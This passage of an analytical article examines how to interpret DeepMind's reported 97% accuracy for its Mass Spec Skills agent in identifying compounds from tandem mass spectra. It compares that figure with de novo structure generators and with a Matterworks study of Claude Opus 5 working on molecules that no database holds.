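Removing a compound completely would take more work because spectra often exist in several places. *MSnLib*, a paper on an open spectral library, describes a collection available from both the data archive Zenodo and GNPS. People can also download MoNA's records, according to NIF's catalogue entry *MassBank of North America* (2025), so an agent with a local copy could search them even if DeepMind blocked the website.

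If DeepMind did remove every spectrum of the test compounds, the agent must have worked out each formula and then picked the right structure from PubChem by its fragments. Its results would then be far better than those published for comparable methods. SIRIUS ranked the right formula first for at best 78% of the CASMI 2022 spectra, and the conventional score that Hoffmann and colleagues tested ranked the right structure first for 49.6% of theirs. Enamine's compounds may be easier to identify than those in the earlier tests, and Gemini can add chemical reasoning, but the gap is very large.

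The agent therefore probably found many of the answers in a library. Argon and Carbon's performance without the skills also suggests this. With internet access alone, they identified at least about two-thirds of the compounds, which would be hard to do from fragments without specialist programs. They could apparently reach at least one library, since 网易 reports that they made mistakes in searching for spectra. Until someone shows that the agent could not retrieve the answers, the 97% is best treated as its accuracy on compounds that already have a public reference spectrum.

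IT之家 adds that the models had restricted access in the internet-only condition, but does not report what DeepMind blocked. Those details affect how to interpret the larger models' improvement from about 70% to 97%. If the restriction kept the models out of MoNA while the skills could still reach it, much of the improvement came from access to the answers. If it stopped the models from installing programs such as matchms, part of the improvement came from having the software. If both conditions had the same access to libraries and software, the comparison is a fair test of the procedures.

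### Three attempts and an exact match

DeepMind gave each spectrum three attempts, so it could have calculated the 97% in several ways. The table shows the single-attempt success rate that would produce that score under each method.

| How DeepMind might have counted | Success rate of a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Average of all attempts | 97% |
| At least one of the three attempts is correct | 69% |
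| At least two of the three attempts are correct | 90% |
| All three attempts are correct | 99% |

The last three rows assume that one attempt's outcome does not affect the odds of the next. In practice, the agent will often fail on a difficult spectrum every time, which brings the figures closer together. If the agent always identified the same 97 compounds and always failed on the other three, every rule would give 97%.

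EconoTimes gives the errors in the internet-only condition as a share of attempts, which suggests that DeepMind averaged across attempts. IT之家 describes the same errors as a share of spectra, so it is unclear whether DeepMind did this. A chemist with a large dataset will probably run each spectrum once, so the average is the most useful figure for them.

It is also unclear what DeepMind counted as an exact match. It may have compared whole structures, including how the atoms are arranged in space, or only which atoms are connected. Researchers often choose the looser comparison. For example, *Mind the Gap*, a study of which metabolites have reference spectra, matched compounds by only the first 14 characters of the InChIKey. This reduced its list from 261,330 different keys to 253,927, or by about 3%.

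The stricter comparison could matter more in DeepMind's test, since mirror-image forms give the same spectrum. Suppose 20 of the 100 compounds had a specified handedness and PubChem listed both forms of each. An agent that relied on the spectrum would have to guess between the forms and would get about ten of the 20 wrong, so it would probably score about 90% even if it got everything else right.

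If DeepMind required the right handedness, a score of 97% would be further evidence that the agent copied structures from library records, unless very few of the compounds have mirror-image forms. If DeepMind compared only the connections between atoms, the score fits what MS/MS can measure but does not show that the agent can determine how the atoms are arranged in space.

### How precise the 97% is

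The result of a test on 100 spectra depends partly on chance. If the agent identified 97 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on similar spectra runs from about 91.5% to 99%. At the lower end, its error rate would be about 8.5%, nearly three times the 3% measured in the test.

A second attempt on the same spectrum provides less new information than an attempt on a different compound, so 300 attempts on 100 spectra are less informative than a test on 300 spectra. The wider interval is safer than the one from 94.4% to 98.4%, which assumes that all 300 attempts were independent.

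The improvement from the skills is much too large to be luck. With internet access alone, Argon and Carbon identified at most 75 of the 100 spectra. The interval for that score is about 66% to 82%, which doesn't overlap with the interval for 97%.

The test is much less useful for comparing the three models once they have the skills. They make only about three errors in every 100 answers, so a better model has little room to score higher. Flash could be a few points less accurate than Carbon without the difference showing in the results. The gap could also be wider on harder spectra, where the agent has to choose between isomers by reasoning about their fragments. A laboratory could reasonably use Flash to look up known compounds, but it should compare the models itself before relying on Flash for the harder cases.

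### From pure compounds to blood and soil

The confidence interval applies only to spectra like those in the test, and reference spectra are usually much cleaner than spectra from real samples. *MSnLib*, for example, describes a library built using flow injection, which carries a compound straight into the instrument without a chromatography column. The library holds the best spectra as well as merged ones. According to the dataset's page, *MSnLib Mass spectral libraries (.mgf and .json)*, its sources include a set of 10,240 Enamine compounds and a set of 4,378 from Enamine and another supplier, Molport, but the builders did not detect every compound.

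That loss affects any test that uses a finished library. A compound that fails to form ions leaves no reference spectrum, so it can't be included in the test. DeepMind's rule about useful fragments removed more of the difficult cases. In a real sample, the molecule a chemist most wants to identify may produce only one or two fragments.

Blood and soil contain thousands of compounds, many of them scarce. Kong and colleagues tested tiny amounts of known compounds and found that a weak signal alone can spoil a library match. Salts and fats in blood or soil can weaken the signal further by reducing how many ions a scarce compound forms.

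Library records usually list the adduct, and some give a calculated precursor mass instead of a measured one. Either would make the formula easier to find. A chemist with an unknown compound may have to infer the adduct and accept some error in the mass. 网易, IT之家 and EconoTimes do not report which of these details DeepMind gave the agent.

The test molecules also differ from those in blood and soil, so success with these drug-like compounds doesn't guarantee success with such samples. REAL compounds consist of building blocks joined by a limited set of reactions, and the bonds between the blocks are often among the first to break. A fragment may therefore correspond to a whole building block, which makes it easier to interpret. Blood, by contrast, contains many fats that differ only in the position of a double bond, and soil contains partly decomposed plant material and pesticide breakdown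 products.

The largest difference is in the share of compounds that the databases cover. Every test compound was in PubChem and had a public reference spectrum, whereas library searches annotate only about 10% of the spectra from human samples. Two developers of DreaMS told The Analytical Scientist that they had built a network of 200 million public spectra, most of which matched nothing in current libraries. For most spectra in a real dataset, the agent would need the longer route through formulas and candidate structures. The test results include no separate accuracy figure for that route.

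The test also doesn't show how often the agent reports that it cannot identify a compound. Every spectrum had a correct answer in PubChem, so the agent could never get credit for declining to name one. In a soil sample, an agent that always named its best candidate would be wrong about every molecule missing from the databases. DeepMind could measure this by adding spectra of such molecules and counting how often the agent reports that it has identified one.

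### Independent checks

In the two days after Brunck and colleagues announced Mass Spec Skills, press coverage repeated DeepMind's own figures. 网易, IT之家 and EconoTimes report no outside attempt to repeat the test and quote no independent critic. Elsewhere in the field, *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) deals with similar pitfalls in evaluating AI for molecule discovery.

An outside group could measure how much the result depends on library searches by removing every spectrum of the 100 compounds from the libraries and rerunning the agent. The group would need the list of compounds and a way to control what the agent can reach online. DeepMind could answer part of the question without a new experiment, since it should be able to tell from its records of the original runs which answers came from a library match and which came from comparing candidate structures with the fragments.

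## Molecules that no database holds

Every compound in DeepMind's test had an entry in PubChem, so a search could always retrieve the right structure. A search cannot find a natural product that nobody has described, or a new breakdown product of a drug. Identifying such a molecule means working out its structure from the spectrum itself, and language models and specialist programs are both much worse at that than at searching.

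### What the agent returns

Yang reports that the agent cannot confirm a structure that is in no database. Instead, it returns a predicted formula, a detailed table of annotated peaks, and the structural pieces that the fragments support, and a chemist continues from there.

If no database held caffeine (C8H10N4O2), the loss of C2H3NO would suggest a nitrogen bonded to a methyl group and a carbonyl (a carbon double-bonded to oxygen). The later loss of CO would suggest a second carbonyl. Those two losses account for six of the molecule's 14 atoms other than hydrogen. The remaining atoms, C5H7N3, could be arranged in many ways, and a chemist would probably need NMR to find the right arrangement.

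Knowing where the sample came from can also help. An unknown compound in a patient's blood may be a drug with one oxygen atom added, and the annotated peaks can show which part of the drug gained the oxygen. Asher and colleagues mention another agent, built on GNPS, that identified several metabolites nobody had annotated before, and experiments later confirmed the identifications.

The agent may fail to detect that a molecule is missing from the databases. A PubChem search by formula usually returns some isomers, and one of them will get the highest fragment score even if the correct structure is not on the list. Neither 杨 nor EconoTimes reports how the agent determines whether its best candidate is good enough.

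### How a program generates a structure

A program can also propose a structure directly from the spectrum, without a list of known candidates, which is called de novo generation. Most current generators work in two steps, linked by a molecular fingerprint, a list of yes-or-no entries that each record whether the molecule contains a particular small arrangement of atoms. *GEMS* (Acikalin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fingerprint with 4,096 entries that describe atoms and their surroundings up to two bonds away. In caffeine's fingerprint, one entry would stand for a nitrogen with a methyl group.

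First, a neural network called an encoder estimates from the spectrum how likely each fingerprint entry is to be a yes. A second network, the decoder, then builds molecules that fit those estimates. Splitting the task helps because few molecules have measured spectra, while software can compute a fingerprint for any known structure. Developers can therefore train the decoder without spectra. The decoders of two leading generators, FRIGID and MS-GPT, learned from collections of 100 million to 230 million structures.

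The decoder in *MS-GPT* (2026) writes a molecule as text, one piece at a time, as a language model writes a sentence. FRIGID starts with fully blanked-out text and fills it in. DiffMS, an older program, starts with random bonds between the atoms and gradually corrects them. Since the fingerprint is only an estimate, a generator makes many attempts and ranks the results. Asher and colleagues had MS-GPT make 2,000 attempts for each spectrum.

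GEMS takes existing candidates and tries to correct them. Each edit reconnects the ends of two bonds differently, which leaves the formula unchanged. One edit can turn caffeine into isocaffeine by moving a methyl group to the other nitrogen in the five-membered ring and shifting a double bond. A neural network chooses the edits by comparing the candidate's fingerprint with the one predicted from the spectrum. GEMS normally starts from five candidates and makes up to three edits to each.

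Mass Spec Skills probably does not include a structure generator. 杨 describes a workflow that goes from spectral libraries to formulas and then to structures from a database, and 网易 does not mention a generator. Recent versions of SIRIUS include one, MSNovelist, but 网易 reports only that the agent uses SIRIUS to work out formulas. Gemini can still suggest a structure from its general knowledge of chemistry.

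### MassSpecGym and the best results so far

Researchers usually compare generators on MassSpecGym, a public benchmark from 2024. When it was released, LabRulez described it as the largest public dataset of tandem mass spectra labelled with structures. It has three tasks: generating a structure from a spectrum, choosing the structure from a list, and predicting a spectrum from a structure.

The test set has 17,556 spectra from about 3,000 molecules. These molecules were chosen to differ substantially from those in the training set, so a generator cannot do well just by making small changes to molecules it was trained on.

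The main score is Top-1 accuracy, the share of spectra for which the first-ranked structure is correct. A structure counts as correct if the first 14 characters of its InChIKey match those of the true structure. Top-10 accuracy is the share of spectra for which any of the first ten structures is correct. Two other scores measure how close a wrong answer is. Tanimoto similarity is the number of fingerprint features two molecules share divided by the number found in either. MCES distance is roughly the number of bonds that differ between them.

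Acikalin and colleagues compared several generators on the full test set, giving each one the correct formula:

| Program | Top-1 accuracy | Top-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMS | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| FRIGID | 18.3% | 22.0% |
| MS-GPT, retrained for the comparison | 23.2% | 27.7% |
| GEMS, starting from MS-GPT's structures | 25.6% | 34.1% |
| GEMS, starting from PubChem isomers | 30.2% | 41.3% |

GEMS has the best result, 30.2%. When Asher and colleagues ran their experiments in August 2026, the record was still MS-GPT's published score of 23.9%. The GEMS paper appeared in October.

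GEMS's 30.2% Top-1 accuracy depends on PubChem. Acikalin and colleagues removed the correct structure from the starting candidates, so GEMS had to make at least one edit to reach it, but close relatives remained. A molecule that no database holds may not have close relatives in PubChem either. When they also removed every isomer with a Tanimoto similarity of 0.7 or more to the answer, accuracy fell to 23.9%. This is close to the 25.6% that GEMS achieved when it started from MS-GPT's structures instead of PubChem's. On this benchmark, the best generators therefore get about one spectrum in four right when the molecule is unlike anything in the databases.

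Real unknowns are harder because nobody can supply the correct formula. *MARLIN* (2026) describes a generator that works without it and reaches 16.9% on NPLIB1, the benchmark that Che and colleagues used to test formula programs. In the same comparison, FRIGID scored 14.9% with a predicted formula. Acikalin and colleagues list FRIGID at 25.0% on NPLIB1 with the correct formula, so it may lose a large share of its correct answers to formula errors.

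Errors in the predicted fingerprint also lower accuracy. GEMS found the correct structure for 46.9% of the MassSpecGym spectra but ranked it first for only 30.2%. When Acikalin and colleagues ranked the same candidates with the molecule's true fingerprint, Top-1 accuracy rose to 45.1%. A better encoder could improve the results considerably even if the search found no additional structures.

### The Matterworks study

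Asher and colleagues work for Matterworks, a Massachusetts company with its own generator. They investigated whether a general language model could do this task and which tools it would need. Anthropic had reported in June 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 could work out structures from NMR data without tools, solving all 15 test problems in at least two of three attempts. But success with NMR did not guarantee success with MS/MS, because an NMR signal mostly reflects an atom's immediate surroundings, while a fragment can form through rearrangements that involve distant parts of a molecule.

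The researchers chose 100 compounds from MassSpecGym's test set, with one spectrum each. Half were well documented, with a common name and at least 100 linked papers in PubMed. The undocumented half had no linked papers and only a systematic chemical name. The researchers paired compounds across the two groups by mass and number of peaks, so that the spectra would be about equally difficult.

For each compound, Claude Opus 5 received the peak list, the precursor's m/z and the correct formula, and had to return five structures in order of likelihood. It had no internet access and could not search a database. In the runs with tools, its instructions were to write down its own candidates before using any tool, so that it could compare them with the tools' results.

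The researchers then added one tool at a time. The first assigned possible formulas to the peaks. The second, a simulator called GLACIER, predicted the spectrum of any structure the model proposed. The last was a generator, and they tested three: FRIGID, MS-GPT and Matterworks' own LSM-GEN. The table shows Top-1 accuracy.

| Tools available to Claude Opus 5 | Well-documented compounds | Undocumented compounds |
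|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 2% |
| Peak annotation | 62% | 2% |
| Peak annotation and simulator | 56% | 2% |
| Both, with FRIGID | 68% | 12% |
| Both, with MS-GPT | 86% | 26% |
| Both, with LSM-GEN | 80% | 38% |

Peak annotation and simulation can only help test structures the model has already proposed. For the undocumented compounds, it almost never proposed the right one, so these tools made no difference. The drop from 62% to 56% after the simulator was added amounts to three compounds and could be due to chance. Only the generators improved the results for undocumented compounds.

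### Recall instead of reasoning

Without tools, the model mostly recognised familiar molecules, so its accuracy depended on how much people had written about a compound. It may also have been trained on some of the spectra. PubChem pages for 31 of the 100 compounds list the five strongest peaks of a measured spectrum. The model identified 61% of these compounds and 12% of the others. LSM-GEN and FRIGID did about equally well on both groups, and MS-GPT did slightly worse on the compounds with listed peaks, so those compounds were not simply easier. But training on the spectra cannot explain the whole difference, because the model still identified 32% of the well-documented compounds with no peaks on PubChem.

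The generators' accuracy also fell on undocumented compounds, but by a factor of two to four, compared with 26 for the language model. One possible reason for the generators' drop is that the encoders' training data included closer relatives of the well-documented compounds.

### Choosing from a list

When the agent used a generator, its main task was to choose among the structures the generator proposed. The next table compares the agent's accuracy with that of the generator's top-ranked structure, and with the share of spectra for which the generator's list included the correct structure.

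| Compounds and generator | Generator's first choice correct | Correct structure on the list | Agent's first choice correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented, FRIGID | 24% | 30% | 68% |
| Well documented, MS-GPT | 48% | 58% | 86% |
| Well documented, LSM-GEN | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| Undocumented, FRIGID | 6% | 12% | 12% |
| Undocumented, MS-GPT | 18% | 36% | 26% |
| Undocumented, LSM-GEN | 32% | 40% | 38% |

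For well-documented compounds, the agent often supplied an answer that the generator had missed. With MS-GPT, it correctly identified 15 compounds whose structures were not on the generator's list. It almost never did this for undocumented compounds, so the list effectively limited its accuracy. When the agent was wrong, it was usually because neither it nor its tools had proposed the correct structure.

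Asher and colleagues conclude that the agent ranks candidates well, even for undocumented compounds, but the evidence for the undocumented ones is weak. FRIGID's list included the correct structure for only six of them, and the agent put it first for four. The agent got three more correct answers than FRIGID's own first choices, four more than MS-GPT's and three more than LSM-GEN's, out of 50 in each case. Gains this small could be due to chance. The gains for well-documented compounds were much larger, but many of those came from recall.

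### Limits of the study

The study tested one language model at one time, and another model might do better. The number of linked papers is only a rough guide to what was in the model's training data, because Anthropic does not publish that data. All the compounds are in PubChem, so even the undocumented ones are already known to chemistry and may have been in the training data.

All the authors are employees and shareholders of Matterworks, whose generator, LSM-GEN, produced the best result on undocumented compounds. They do not disclose how LSM-GEN is built, so outsiders cannot easily check that result. However, they trained its decoder under stricter conditions, removing close relatives of the test molecules from the training data, while the developers of FRIGID and MS-GPT removed only the test molecules themselves. MS-GPT's developers also started from an existing model whose training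 data may have included the test molecules, which would give MS-GPT an advantage in the comparison.

### Why the scores are so far below 97%

DeepMind's agent could search the internet, and its test compounds were all in PubChem and had public reference spectra. The Matterworks agent had to produce the structure without a library or a database. So the 97% measures how well an agent finds known molecules, while the 38% measures how well one works out a structure it cannot look up. The two tests also used different language models and different compounds.

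For a molecule in no database, Mass Spec Skills most resembles the earlier version of the Matterworks agent, which had no generator and also scored 2% on undocumented compounds. But Mass Spec Skills can retrieve isomers from PubChem, and these are often close to the correct structure. Acikalin and colleagues removed the correct structure from PubChem for each NPLIB1 spectrum and selected the five isomers that best fitted the predicted fingerprint. For at least 73% of the spectra, one of the five was within three bond edits of the correct structure. So the top candidate from Mass Spec Skills could be a useful starting point for a chemist even when it is wrong.

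### Which spectra deserve the expensive method

Claude Opus 5 with MS-GPT cost up to $1.15 per spectrum, while MS-GPT alone cost about 4 cents. The agent gave more correct answers, but each one still cost about $2, roughly 20 times as much as a correct answer from a generator alone. Most of the money was spent on the text the language model read and wrote. Without tools, the model cost slightly more, at $1.27 per spectrum, because it often used up its allowance listing and rejecting structures.

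Asher and colleagues therefore recommend resolving most spectra by searching spectral libraries and structure databases, giving most of the rest to a generator alone, and using the agent only for the few that matter most. Mass Spec Skills already automates the searches. To add the later stages, a laboratory could write a skill that runs a public generator such as FRIGID or MS-GPT, and have Gemini compare the generator's proposals with the fragments.

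A plant compound that kills resistant bacteria would justify the cost of a dollar or two, which is trivial compared with weeks of laboratory work. But even the best agent in the study was wrong about most undocumented compounds, so the laboratory would have to confirm the proposed structure. It could not buy a reference standard, because nobody has made the molecule, so its chemists would have to synthesise the compound or isolate enough of it from the plant for NMR.
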